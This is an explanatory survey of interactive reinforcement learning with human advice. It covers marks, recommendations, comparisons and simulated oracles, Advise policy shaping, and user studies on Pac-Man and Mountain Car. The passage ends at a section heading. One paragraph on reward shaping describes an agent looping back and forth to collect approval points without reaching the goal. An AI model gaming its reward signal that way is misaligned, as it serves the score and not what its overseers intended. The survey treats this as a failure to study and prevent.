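# Simulated and real human advice in reinforcement learning: interfaces for judging, advising and demonstrating, and how informative the advice is

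## What a human adviser gives a learning agent, and what it is measured against

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn higher scores. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person may also mark the agent's actions right or wrong, suggest what to do next, rate the agent live, pick the better of two clips of its behaviour, or demonstrate the task. Much of the research on these methods involves no people, however. Researchers often test a learning method with a program that generates advice from the task's own score. Two questions for the field are whether advice teaches an agent as much as the score itself would have, and whether these programs predict what real people do.

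### A board of nine squares

An agent moves around a three-by-three grid, starting in the south-west corner. The goal is the north-east corner, and the middle square is a pit. On each turn the agent moves north, south, east or west, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. The agent loses 1 point for every move, gains 10 for reaching the goal and loses 10 for entering the pit. Reaching the goal or the pit ends the game. This scoring has precedents in *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013), which subtracted a point for each time step of a tiny Pac-Man game, and *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies* (Sahni, Harrison and colleagues, 2016), which used grids with 10 points for the goal and minus 10 for a pit.

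The square the agent stands on is its state, and the move it makes is its action. The points are the true reward, the score programmed into the task for each step (many papers write "ground-truth reward"). Their sum over a game, or over a short clip of one, is the return. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. An agent that goes north twice and then east twice earns 10 − 4 = 6, as does one that goes east twice and then north twice. Going north once and then east ends in the pit, with a return of −12. The board therefore has two equally good routes, and it matters a lot whether an adviser knows both or only one.

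How does the agent find either route alone? One standard method, Q-learning, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a: an estimate of the return that will follow. After each move the program corrects the entry by a rule that Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, give in their survey:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

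Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 1, every entry starts at zero, and the first game is north, north, east, east. The entry for the last move rises to 4.5, half of 10 − 1. The three earlier entries drop to −0.5, because the agent has received only the −1 for moving there. If it takes the same route again, the entry for the third move rises to 1.5 while the first two fall further. The value of the goal spreads backwards one square per trip. This matters little on nine squares, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that good play in an Atari video game takes thousands of hours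 of experience.

### What each interface collects

After the agent moves north from its starting corner, a person watching the board presses one key for "right" or another for "wrong", and the program stores that mark with the state and the action. With a suggestion interface, the person names an action, such as "north", before the agent moves. With a live rating, the person taps keys or turns a dial while the agent keeps moving, and the agent receives a stream of numbers. People react late, so the program also has to work out which move each number refers to.

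For a comparison, the person watches two clips, such as "north, north" and "north, south", and says which is better. For a demonstration, the person plays the game and the program records four state-action pairs. An intervention is a halfway form in which the person takes control when things go badly and then hands it back.

Marks, ratings and comparisons are evaluative advice, which judges what the agent has already done. A suggestion is informative advice, which tells the agent what it should do next. Najar and Chetouani make nearly the same distinction, between feedback on past actions and guidance on future ones, and treat demonstrations separately because the teacher has to perform the task. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and sorts advice along nine dimensions. One dimension is the number of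 options the adviser chooses from. On the board, a mark is one of two options, a suggestion is one of four, and a demonstration of four moves is one of 4⁴ = 256 sequences.

Demonstrations are sometimes as efficient as this count suggests, but the count is only an upper limit on what the advice can convey, and it leaves out what the person must be able to do. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, give the analogy of sports coaches, who improve athletes whose skills they could not demonstrate themselves.

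### Advice on top of the reward, and advice instead of it

In the experiments of Griffith and colleagues, the agent receives both the points and the adviser's marks. The points define the task and the marks only have to help the agent learn it sooner, so poor advice mostly slows learning. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) used Pac-Man boards on which Q-learning always reached an optimal policy eventually, so it scored each set of advice by the agent's average result over 1,000 games of learning.

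Even added advice can harm learning if the program incorporates it badly. Reward shaping turns marks into extra points to guide the agent towards the goal. If "right" is worth 3 points, an agent that steps north, back south and north again collects 3 − 2 = 1 point per lap for as long as the adviser approves of the step north, and it can keep doing this without reaching the goal. Griffith and colleagues object that researchers choose such conversions ad hoc for each game. Their alternative, policy shaping, uses the marks directly to change the probabilities of actions and leaves the reward unchanged.

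An adviser's role changes when the agent can't see the true reward. Christiano and colleagues hid that reward, so the agent learned about the goal only from people's comparisons. They trained a reward model, a network that predicts human judgements, and the agent maximised the model's output as its reward. If the adviser is consistently wrong, the agent learns the wrong task, and more practice only makes it better at that task. Whether advice is as informative as the true reward is a well-defined question mainly in this setting; when the agent has both, the question is how much the advice adds.

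### Why researchers simulate the adviser

A simulated user is a program that gives advice in place of a person. (Papers on comparisons tend to call it a scripted teacher or a synthetic labeller.) It makes large experiments practical. Each of Griffith and colleagues' learning curves averages 500 runs of 300 games, and 150,000 games are too many for people to mark. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, list expense, time, differences between people and the difficulty of repeating a study among the reasons for using one. A participant who comes back for a second experiment already knows how the agent behaves, and may be tired of it. A program starts afresh every time, and the experimenter can change how often it answers or errs while keeping everything else the same. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative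 AI* (2025) also gives control and reproducibility as reasons to use simulated users for testing interactive AI systems in general.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, adds a reason to simulate human advice that is separate from the cost of paying people. Researchers can't observe a person's reward function, so they can't measure how well the agent served it. If a program gives the answers based on a known reward function, they can score the agent against that function.

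An oracle is a simulated user that always follows either the true reward or one fixed winning policy, and these two definitions produce different advisers.

The reward-based oracle for comparisons adds up the true reward in each clip and prefers the larger sum. Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 and Lee and colleagues in 2021, and *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from unreliable comparisons, still defines its oracle that way. On the board, "north, north" and "north, south" both lose 2 points, so the oracle scores them as tied, although any person would see that the first makes progress and the second ends where it began. Christiano and colleagues' oracle reported indifference in such cases, while the formula in *B-Pref* awards a tie to the second clip.

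The policy-based oracle compares each action with what a known good policy would have done. Cederborg and colleagues ran Q-learning until it produced a policy that always won at Pac-Man. Their program then returned "right" for moves that matched the policy and "wrong" for moves that differed, and gave no feedback on state-action pairs that had not come up in that training run. Griffith and colleagues labelled the best action in each state by hand. Where several were equally good, they changed the game to fit the oracle by taking 10 points off all but one. *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) also uses a reference policy, and says this is to keep human inconsistency and limited attention from affecting a comparison between algorithms.

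On a board with two good routes, the policy-based oracle has an obvious weakness. If its winning policy opens with north, it marks east as wrong, and east is just as good. Sahni and colleagues took this apart with four oracles, all of them faithful to at least one best policy:

- the all-policy oracle approves every best action;
- the single-policy oracle approves one best action per state and rejects the rest;
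- the single-path oracle comments only along one route and is silent elsewhere;
- the adaptive oracle starts by approving every best action, then increasingly favours the one the agent has tried most.

The adaptive rule approves a best action with probability exp(n − n_max), where n is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state and n_max is the count for the most-used best action there. If north and east are both best opening moves, and the agent has opened north five times and east three times, the rule approves east with probability e⁻², about 14%.

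The choice of oracle changed how fast the agents learned. In a grid with one safe route and one lined with pits, agents with the all-policy oracle fell measurably short of the best average reward until episode 177. With a single-policy oracle that steered them along the route lined with pits, they fell short only until episode 109. Sahni and colleagues think the single-policy advice worked faster because it reduced how much of the grid the agent explored. Comparisons between human advice and "perfect" oracle advice therefore depend on which oracle is used.

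Bignold and colleagues note that a simulated user needs a solution to draw on, so it can only test agents on problems that someone has already solved. Human advice is least needed on those problems. They therefore recommend simulated users for early development and say that these do not replace people.

Repeatability also does not make a simulated user accurate. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) tested one AI assistant on 90 simulated cooking episodes, changing only the language model that played the user. The assistant succeeded within the deadline in 28.9% of episodes with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the user and 2.2% with Qwen3.8-27B. The experiment did not involve teaching an agent, but a ranking of teaching methods could also depend on which simulated user is chosen.

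### Three comparisons and their yardsticks

"As informative as the true reward" can refer to any of three experiments, and papers slide between them.

One comparison has people and an oracle use the same interface, to test whether the oracle predicts people's feedback. The comparison is fair only if both judge the same behaviour. Cederborg and colleagues ensured this by having 26 volunteers and the oracle assess the same moves in the same videos, so no teacher had an easier agent to judge.

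Another experiment compares advice, human or simulated, with training on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on simulated robot tasks with 700 answers from a person, with 350, 700 or 1,400 answers from an oracle, and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the real reward. Lee and colleagues express the comparison as the normalised return, which is the average return of agents that learned from advice divided by the average return of agents that learned from the true reward. If an agent trained on advice averages 3 on the nine-square board and one trained on the true reward averages 6, the normalised return is 0.5. The ratio can exceed 1, since a person may give credit for partial progress that the programmed reward does not count. People can also teach better than a poor oracle when both teach less than the true reward would, so a win for people in the first experiment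 does not show how their advice compares with the true reward.

The remaining experiment compares interfaces per unit of human effort, so the result depends heavily on the unit. Lee and colleagues fix a budget of labels, meaning answered questions. Labels are easy to count, but they take very different amounts of time. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work that had people compare whole trajectories, yet used less than ten times the human time, because their clips lasted only one or two seconds. They also found that clips were nearly as quick to compare as single states and significantly more useful to the agent. At 3 to 5 seconds an answer, 700 comparisons take between 35 minutes and an hour. Minutes are a better unit than labels, but still a rough one, because an hour from a surgeon counts the same as an hour from a passer-by. Metz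 and colleagues also consider mental load and the expertise a task demands.

Label agreement, the share of questions that two advisers answer the same way, can be measured without training an agent. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) uses a related measure for simulated chatbot users. It checks whether the simulator criticises the assistant when the real user did, over 4,000 held-out conversations, and combines missed and false criticisms into a single F1 score. Label agreement gives every disagreement the same weight, even though a dispute on the board over whether to open north or east makes no difference to the agent, while one on the square beside the pit can make it lose the game.

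### When people want something else

Return, normalised return and agreement with an oracle are all based on the true reward. Suppose the adviser wants the agent to wait two turns in a corner while somebody walks past, and teaches it to do so. The agent now needs six turns, its return drops from 6 to 4, and its normalised return is 0.67. An oracle would mark both waiting turns as wrong. The agent scores worse on all three measures, even though it learned exactly what the adviser wanted, because whoever programmed the reward did not consider the passer-by.

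Besides the benchmark tasks, Christiano and colleagues trained agents to do a backflip and to drive with the flow of traffic, goals for which they had no reward function. They could judge the results only by having a person watch, and they say the method's practical use would be in tasks of this kind.

A person and the oracle can also disagree because the oracle is wrong. In a maze task in *Preference Transformer* (2023), a person labelled correctly by noticing which way the simulated robot was heading, while the oracle, a scripted teacher that added up rewards, got the label wrong. A low agreement rate doesn't distinguish this case from one where the person made a mistake or wanted a different behaviour. Metz and colleagues observe that when the judgement is a matter of taste, a true reward may not exist. In that case the normalised return can't be calculated, because it has no denominator.

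## Marking actions as right or wrong: 26 people teach Pac-Man

A teacher marks moves with two keys, one for right and one for wrong, and the program must interpret each mark. Cederborg and colleagues object to converting the marks into points for the agent to maximise, because the teacher would have to make the points add up correctly over a whole game, which they think is too much to expect. A move that causes trouble would need a penalty bigger than all the later praise for limiting the damage. They also cite evidence that people praise more than they criticise, and stop praising once the agent seems to have learned the task. An agent that maximises praise would then receive less of it for playing well.

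Policy shaping instead treats a mark as a judgment of one action in one state, so the program doesn't have to convert praise into points. Griffith and colleagues based their 2013 algorithm, Advise, on this idea. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still distinguishes policy shaping, which it classes as guidance that acts on the policy, from methods that replace the reward with a prediction of people's live ratings.

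### From marks to probabilities

Advise keeps a running score d for every action in every state, which is the number of "right" marks minus the number of "wrong" ones. It also has one setting, C, the probability that any given mark is correct. Suppose an action has r "right" marks and w "wrong" marks, and that before any marks it was as likely to be good as bad. If the action is good, the probability of those marks is C^r (1 − C)^w. If it is bad, the probability is (1 − C)^r C^w. Bayes' rule turns these into the probability that the action is good, and only the difference d = r − w survives:

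P(good) = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

With C = 0.7 and d = 2, the formula gives 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845. An unmarked action stays at 0.5, and one with d = −2 drops to about 0.155. If C is 0.5, the teacher is guessing, and the formula returns 0.5 regardless of the marks.

The agent also derives action probabilities from the rewards it has received. In the version that Cederborg and colleagues used, each probability is proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the action's entry in the Q-learning table and the temperature τ controls how often the agent tries actions with lower entries. Advise multiplies each action's two probabilities and rescales the products to add up to 1.

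For example, a new agent in the starting corner of the nine-square board gives each direction a probability of 0.25. The teacher has marked north right twice and marked nothing else. The products are 0.25 × 0.845 = 0.211 for north and 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 for each of the others, so after rescaling the agent goes north 36% of the time and in each other direction 21%. Experience can outweigh the marks: if the agent's own probability for east is already 90%, and the teacher has mistakenly marked east wrong twice and north right twice, the agent still goes east 69% of the time.

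Griffith and colleagues assumed that the teacher has a single best action in mind for each state. This makes an action's weight proportional to (C / (1 − C))^d, which has no upper limit. If north has a score of 4 and east a score of 2, north gets more than five times the weight of east. Cederborg and colleagues used the formula above, which gives weights of 0.97 and 0.84, so their agent could keep using both routes.

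Both versions assume that errors are independent, which is probably the weakest part of the model. As Cederborg and colleagues admit, a person who misjudges a move once will probably misjudge it again. If C = 0.7, five identical mistakes about a move would lead the program to assign a 98.6% probability to the wrong judgment.

### Simulated teachers who answer rarely or badly

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher instead of people. The games were Pac-Man on a five-by-five board with two food pellets and a ghost, and a four-by-four version of Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road between cars and water hazards. They could adjust L, the probability that the teacher marked a move, and C, the probability that the mark was correct.

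They compared Advise with reward shaping and two other methods that first convert marks into numbers. Action biasing adds a mark's value to the action's estimated value, but only when the learner is choosing an action. Control sharing sometimes simply takes the best-marked action. They scored each method by its total reward over 300 games, relative to the same learner without advice, on a scale where 1 is the maximum possible.

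When the teacher marked every move correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, against 0.58 and 0.16 for action biasing and 0.54 and 0.11 for reward shaping. A teacher who marked half the moves, with 80% of the marks correct, gave a mixed result: action biasing led in Pac-Man (0.25 to 0.13) and Advise in Frogger (0.22 to 0.09). The largest gaps came from a teacher who marked every move but was right only 55% of the time. In Pac-Man, Advise then finished level with the unadvised learner, at −0.01, while reward shaping fell to −0.47 and control sharing to −2.87. (The printed table attaches the wrong settings to these scores; the paper's discussion makes clear which teacher they belong to.)

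The comparison somewhat favored Advise, which was given the teacher's true reliability, while the other methods kept settings tuned for a perfect teacher. Griffith and colleagues partly addressed this in a follow-up test by trying larger values per mark in action biasing. In Pac-Man, a value of 1,000 helped with the 80% reliable teacher but seriously hurt performance with the 55% one. The right value therefore depends on how reliable the teacher is, and the other methods have no setting that represents reliability directly.

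Griffith and colleagues also gave Advise a wrong value of C. With C set to 0.55 when the true reliability was 0.8, the agent learned little faster than it did alone. Setting C to 1.0 made it learn faster still in these two games, although they warn that overconfidence can produce a worse final policy when marks are rare. On a larger Frogger board with 33,360 labelled states and unchanged settings, Advise still helped, but the other three methods made almost no difference. Their influence faded at a fixed rate that had suited the small board.

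### The same games, judged by people and an oracle

The simulated teacher in those tests made its mistakes at random, and there was no particular reason to expect people to do the same. Cederborg and colleagues therefore recruited 26 volunteers from their campus. Each volunteer played Pac-Man for five minutes, practised marking on one video, and then marked a five-minute video for each of two further boards. The videos showed games played by the experimenters, who won some of them. Pac-Man paused briefly after each move, and the volunteer could press "c" for a correct action or "b" for a bad one. The oracle marked the same moves by comparing them with one winning policy.

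A Q-learning agent then played 1,000 games with each set of marks. It had the whole set from the first game, and C was 0.7. The agent gained 500 points for clearing the board and 10 for each pellet, and lost 500 if the ghost caught it and 1 for every step. The researchers expected people's marks to be useful but worse than the oracle's. The agent's average scores during learning were as follows.

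| Source of the marks | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People, told nothing about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People, told that silence means "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People, told that silence means "could have done better" | 459 | 410 |

The oracle's marks added 18 points to the agent's average on each board. People's marks added 36 on board 2 and 59 on board 3.

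The published 95% intervals are narrow (±4 points for people on board 3), but they are based on 780 training runs, 30 for each of the 26 teachers, and runs that share a teacher aren't independent. If we count only the 26 teachers and attribute all of the spread to differences between them, the interval widens to about ±22 points on board 3 and ±6 on board 2, but people still beat the oracle on both boards.

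The agent received the true reward throughout, so the marks only had to speed up its learning. People's marks added more to the reward than this oracle's did, but that doesn't show whether they could have taught Pac-Man to an agent without a score. The volunteers judged recordings, so they also couldn't adapt their marks as the agent improved.

### Why people's marks worked better

Cederborg and colleagues found that the oracle's marks were clearly bad in a number of states. It had marked moves as wrong because they belonged to another winning strategy, whereas a person could approve of several good strategies. The oracle's marks were sound where only one move would escape the ghost, which is presumably why they helped at all.

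With Advise, this could make a large difference on the nine-square board, where north and east are equally good opening moves. Suppose a teacher marks each of the four opening moves twice and the agent has no experience yet. If the teacher approves only north, the agent goes north 64% of the time and east 12%, the same as for a move into a wall. If the teacher approves both, the agent takes each 42% of the time.

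Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, had ten volunteers teach an agent on a small Pac-Man board and again found that people taught it better than an oracle with one winning policy. They offer the same explanation, but they used the same game and the same kind of oracle, so their study adds more confidence in the result than in the explanation.

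Sahni and colleagues point out that the 2015 experiment could not verify the reason. People may instead have been guiding the agent towards a winning policy that was easier to learn. In Sahni and colleagues' simulations, narrower advice also worked better on a larger, ten-by-ten grid with pits, where 57 states each had two best moves. An oracle that approved only the moves along a single safe path taught the agent faster than one that approved every best move. When the agent started each game on a random square, approving every best move worked best, because the agent had to play well everywhere. Pac-Man probably falls somewhere in between. Its deadly ghost makes it useful to steer the agent away from danger, but the ghost also turns at random at junctions, which drives the agent into unfamiliar positions.

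People also don't always approve every winning route. Sahni, Harrison and colleagues found in *Policy shaping in domains with multiple optimal policies* (2016) that, in a grid with a risky route and a safe one, 60% of participants preferred to discourage the risky one. An oracle that approves every optimal action would misrepresent those teachers too.

### What silence means

The volunteers in the Pac-Man experiment left about 30% of moves unmarked. Advise normally ignores an unmarked move, leaving d unchanged. Cederborg and colleagues investigated whether the absence of a mark carried information.

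After the volunteers had marked both boards, the experimenters told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that silence would mean it could have done better. Everyone then marked the same two videos again, mirrored left to right so that they looked new. The "no mistake" instruction made the marks less useful, and on board 3 they were now no more useful than the oracle's. The other instruction changed little. The "no mistake" group may have felt free to stay silent about decent moves, so the agent received fewer positive marks to distinguish those moves from ones that nobody had judged.

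The researchers then reused the marks from the uninstructed round and changed only how the agent interpreted silence. Counting silence as "right" improved learning on both boards. It also worked better than counting silence as "wrong" with marks from teachers who had been told that silence meant "could have done better".

A check by Cederborg and colleagues weakens the conclusion that people are silent when they are satisfied. They gave the agent two fake sets of marks, one with every move in the videos marked right and one with every move marked wrong. The all-right set worked significantly better. The experimenters' moves in the videos were better than random ones, and a random player almost always dies on these boards, so any rule that favours the recorded moves will help, whatever the teachers meant.

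Other experiments suggest that trainers mean different things by silence. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), people trained a cartoon dog to chase off rats that came from 12 points around the screen. In 125 of 227 sessions with volunteers, the trainers usually rewarded correct moves and said nothing about wrong ones. In 93 sessions they responded to most moves of both kinds, and in only six did they mainly punish. The researchers had recruited partly from dog-training communities, where trainers often reward good behaviour and ignore the rest. Among paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, trainers responded to most moves of both kinds in about 86% of sessions, whether the agent looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow.

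Loftin and colleagues model this with three probabilities: the chance ε that the trainer misjudges a move, and the chances μ₊ and μ₋ that the trainer stays silent after judging it correct or incorrect. A trainer who mostly rewards might have μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. Silence then follows a correct move with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and a wrong move with probability 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. This makes silence fairly strong evidence that the move was wrong, the opposite of the interpretation that worked best in Pac-Man. One of their algorithms, I-SABL, estimates the trainer's habits from situations where explicit marks have already revealed the correct move, and interprets silence accordingly. In their user studies, the algorithms needed less feedback than ones that treated marks as numerical rewards. The dog's task was simpler than Pac-Man, though, because its moves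 had no effect on where the next rat appeared.

### Inconsistent teachers and five ways of using their marks

Yu and colleagues wanted to know which way of using feedback still works when the teacher is careless. They tested the three methods that Griffith and colleagues had compared with Advise, but not Advise itself. They also tested Q augmentation, which adds the value of a mark to the agent's Q estimate. Their fifth method chooses one of these four for each game, favouring those that have earned higher returns.

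The harshest test used Cart-Pole, in which the agent keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right. A simulated teacher commented on every step and was right half the time, so its feedback contained no information. All four fixed methods did worse than an agent with no teacher, and control sharing never settled on a policy. When the teacher was right 51% of the time, reward shaping did slightly better than the agent with no teacher. A teacher who commented on only 1% of steps but was right 80% of the time helped every method.

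Action biasing and control sharing, which let marks directly affect the choice of move, suffered more than reward shaping and Q augmentation when errors were common. Reward shaping and Q augmentation were sensitive to the value of a mark. After Yu and colleagues raised it from 10 to 100, even a few errors did a lot of damage. Switching between methods was more robust than using any one of them.

The ten volunteers worked through runs of 30,000 Pac-Man games. Each run took an hour or more, and by default the volunteers gave input on about 1% of steps. The switching method learned best from them, and feedback early in training helped much more than the same amount spread out or given later. In Cart-Pole, the fixed methods barely improved on learning without feedback, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the mental load of judging a pole in continuous motion.

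### Asking a crowd about the doubtful moves

Policy shaping is still used, sometimes with advice from a model instead of a person. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) uses human guidance to bias an agent's exploration, and in *Teaching RL Agents to Act Better* (2025) a vision-language model proposes actions early in training. When the marks come from people, Advise has practical drawbacks because it needs a value for C, assumes one teacher and requires many marks.

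*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) extends Advise to several teachers and estimates the reliability of each during learning. The program uses the marks to estimate which actions are best, revises each teacher's C according to how well their marks fit those estimates, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. A teacher with a C of 0.3 is wrong more often than right, so the formula counts that teacher's "right" as evidence against the move. In Pac-Man, agents that assumed a C of 0.8 learned poorly when the true value was different. Agents that estimated C did well at every level tested, although assuming 0.8 worked best when that value was correct.

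The method also chooses which moves to ask about. After a game, the program calculates the probability p that each move was the best one available, given both the marks and the rewards so far. With N actions to choose from, complete ignorance means p = 1/N, so the program first rescales:

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)/(N − 1))

It then computes the entropy of p′, a measure of uncertainty that peaks at 1 when p′ is one half. With four actions, a move with p = 0.25 scores 1, and a move that is 90% certain to be best scores about 0.22. The program requests marks on the moves with the highest scores.

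Erskine and colleagues tested this with four simulated teachers, all derived from one trained policy, with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The agent again received the true reward. One task was to control insulin doses in a simulator of type 1 diabetes. During training, a simulated adult's blood glucose stayed in the target range 60.6% of the time without marks, 80.4% with marks on randomly chosen moves, and 88.6% with marks on the most uncertain moves. The figures for a simulated child were 36.7%, 49.5% and 54.4%. For both patients, most of the gain came from having marks rather than from choosing which moves to mark.

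Choosing the questions helped more on some tasks than on others. In Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses a grid without falling through holes, the learning score on the map with the most gates the agent must pass through rose from 19.1 with random questions to 26.4 with selected ones. On the open map it rose only from 32.9 to 34.8, and in Taxi, a larger grid with many workable routes, random and selected questions gave practically equal scores. Erskine and colleagues suggest that on open maps the agent is mainly unsure which of several acceptable moves to make, so a teacher's answer makes little difference.

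## Suggesting the next action, waypoint or subgoal

Marking a move "wrong" rules it out, but the agent still has to find a better one. An adviser who says "go left" names the better move, and can do so before the agent makes a mistake. However, the adviser has to know which move is better, and the agent has to receive the advice while it still applies.

### Ten judges and ten recommenders

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022, first circulated in 2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, had some people judge an agent's last action and others recommend its next one. The task was Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley has an engine too weak to climb the hill on the right. The car has to rock back and forth until it has enough speed, and it loses a point for every step this takes. The best policy is to keep accelerating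 in whichever direction the car is already moving.

Twenty university students with no experience of machine learning took part, ten as judges and ten as recommenders. The experimenters spent five minutes explaining the task to each student, including the solution. Each student had two keys and could also do nothing. Judges used the keys to add a point to the agent's reward or take one away, while recommenders used them to make the car accelerate left or right on its next step. Students had half a second per step to respond, which they could lengthen or shorten by a quarter. Each taught for one episode and stopped when they thought the car had learned or when they were tired of advising.

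Recommenders gave advice on more than twice as many steps as judges did. A well-advised car finishes sooner and leaves fewer steps to comment on, so the paper also reports advice as a share of the steps available. By that measure, recommenders advised almost twice as often as judges. Their advice was also almost twice as accurate, measured against the best policy. The paper concludes that recommenders were willing to help for longer, but its evidence for this is in steps, not minutes. Students gave advice on only 9.15 steps on average.

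Recommenders were almost twice as accurate as judges, and accuracy can't exceed 100%, so judges can't have been right much more than half the time. They would have done about as well by pressing keys at random, even though they had just heard the solution.

Bignold and colleagues suggest that the judges made mistakes because they responded late. A student who takes too long to press "wrong" ends up judging the car's next action, which may well be right because an untrained car picks its actions more or less at random. A late "accelerate left" usually does no harm, because left is probably still correct one step later. The locations of the mistakes fit this explanation. Recommenders made most of theirs in the middle of the valley, where the correct direction changes, whereas judges' mistakes were scattered over the whole track. All ten judges also approved more often than they disapproved,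 and on average 66% of their marks were positive.

The differences in the amount of advice are less certain than the difference in accuracy. The paper treats p-values up to 0.1146 as significant, citing its small sample. That threshold is exactly the p-value of one of its own comparisons, on how well students felt the agent followed their advice. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the difference in the number of advised steps is still significant (p = 0.037), but the difference in the share of steps is not (p = 0.11). The students' impressions of the agent are also hard to interpret, because the program forced the car to obey every recommendation, while a judge's mark only adjusted its reward.

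The trial also didn't compare how well the agents learned. Bignold and colleagues cite the 2013 experiments by Griffith and colleagues as evidence that recommendations teach faster, and describe them as a comparison of recommending and judging. But the simulated teacher in those experiments never recommended a move. So the trial is good evidence that people recommend more accurately than they judge when the agent moves twice a second, but weaker evidence about anything else.

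### A simulated adviser with human failings

In a 2021 paper on simulated users, Bignold and colleagues list the human traits that a simulated adviser might need. Two of these are accuracy, which is how often the advice is right, and availability, which is how often the person gives any. Advisers also differ in how late they respond, whether they lean towards praise or criticism, how much of the task they understand, and what they assume about it beforehand. Their goals can also drift away from the agent's. The experimenter can base the values of these traits on observations of people, or try a range of values and see which ones matter.

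The paper also adopts three requirements from research on spoken dialogue systems. A simulated user should do only what the intended user would do, be capable of everything that user might do, and sometimes behave oddly, because real people don't all act like the average person.

Their worked example is a simulated judge for Mountain Car. It follows one rule: agree with any action that accelerates the car in its current direction, and disagree with the rest. Agreement adds 1 to the agent's reward and disagreement subtracts 1. Suppose the judge comments on a fraction v of steps and is right with probability c. A good action then earns an average bonus of

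v × c − v × (1 − c) = v(2c − 1)

and a bad action loses the same amount. A judge who comments on 40% of steps and is right 80% of the time gives good actions an average bonus of 0.24. If the same judge is right only 40% of the time, good actions lose 0.08 on average, and commenting more often makes this worse.

Bignold and colleagues built 36 versions of the judge, varying its accuracy and its availability independently from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points, and trained 100 agents with each version. Learning got much worse as accuracy fell, with the biggest drop at 40%, where the judge was first wrong more often than right. A small amount of mostly accurate advice sped up learning a great deal, and further advice helped less and less.

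The paper does not compare this simulated judge with real ones. The judge's mistakes are random, like those of the simulated teachers in the policy-shaping experiments, and it has no delay. The paper suggests simulating delay by sometimes applying a mark late. As an illustration, suppose the adviser always knows the right answer, the untrained car picks left or right at random, and the correct direction changes once every 20 steps. If every keypress arrives one step late, a judge is right 50% of the time and a recommender 95%. In this example, delay alone produces a gap close to the one in the student trial.

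Accuracy depends on the interface as well as the adviser, since the same person with the same knowledge and reflexes can be nearly perfect with one interface and useless with another. This doesn't prove that delay caused the gap. But a researcher who gives simulated judges and simulated recommenders the same accuracy to make the comparison fair may be leaving out the main difference between them.

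### Directions that last

Each recommendation in Mountain Car applied to only one step, which made directing the agent tedious. Krening (2018), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, proposed that an agent told to go right should keep going right for a while, like a ball that someone has pushed. After a set number of steps, the agent returns to choosing its own actions. The experimenter calculates this number by multiplying the desired time between instructions, in seconds, by the number of steps the agent takes per second. At two steps per second, an instruction meant to last three seconds covers six steps.

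The agent also stores the advised action for each position it passes through while the advice lasts, and repeats that action whenever it returns to that position. New advice for a position replaces the old, so the adviser can correct mistakes.

Krening's test was a small game in which the agent has to find an injured person and carry them to an exit, past a radiation leak. When each instruction lasted five steps, "down" and "right" were enough for the agent to finish in 10 steps with a score of 102, from the first game. Four instructions took it by a safer route, away from the radiation, in 12 steps with a score of 100. This is slightly worse teaching by the true reward, but Krening regards it as an advantage that people can have the task done their way, even if the score is a few points lower.

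In another simulation, an oracle had a recommended action for every square, and the program consulted it at random on 20% of steps. Agents that followed each instruction for five steps did better at first than agents that followed it for one, but later scored lower because they got stuck at walls. An agent would carry an instruction as far as a wall, store it for that square, and keep walking into the wall for many games until the oracle happened to give advice there.

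A person watching this would offer advice. Krening makes the same point, and adds that anyone looking only at the simulated results might have rejected a setting that suits people well. The oracle's answers were all correct, but its timing was unrealistic, because people who give little advice tend to give it where it matters most.

Krening then had 24 people without machine-learning expertise train two agents by voice. One followed directions, and the other used policy shaping to learn from spoken praise and criticism instead of keypresses. Participants found the agent that took directions less frustrating, clearer in how it used their input, and more intelligent. It also earned higher rewards after less training time, although people gave the two agents statistically equal amounts of input.

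The difference between directing and judging may not explain all of this. The agent that took directions always obeyed, and the advice it received stayed in effect. It also had only four words to recognise. For the other agent, sentiment-analysis software trained on film reviews had to sort free remarks such as "You're wasting time" into praise and criticism. Any sorting errors would have made judging look less effective.

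### Learning to follow a coach

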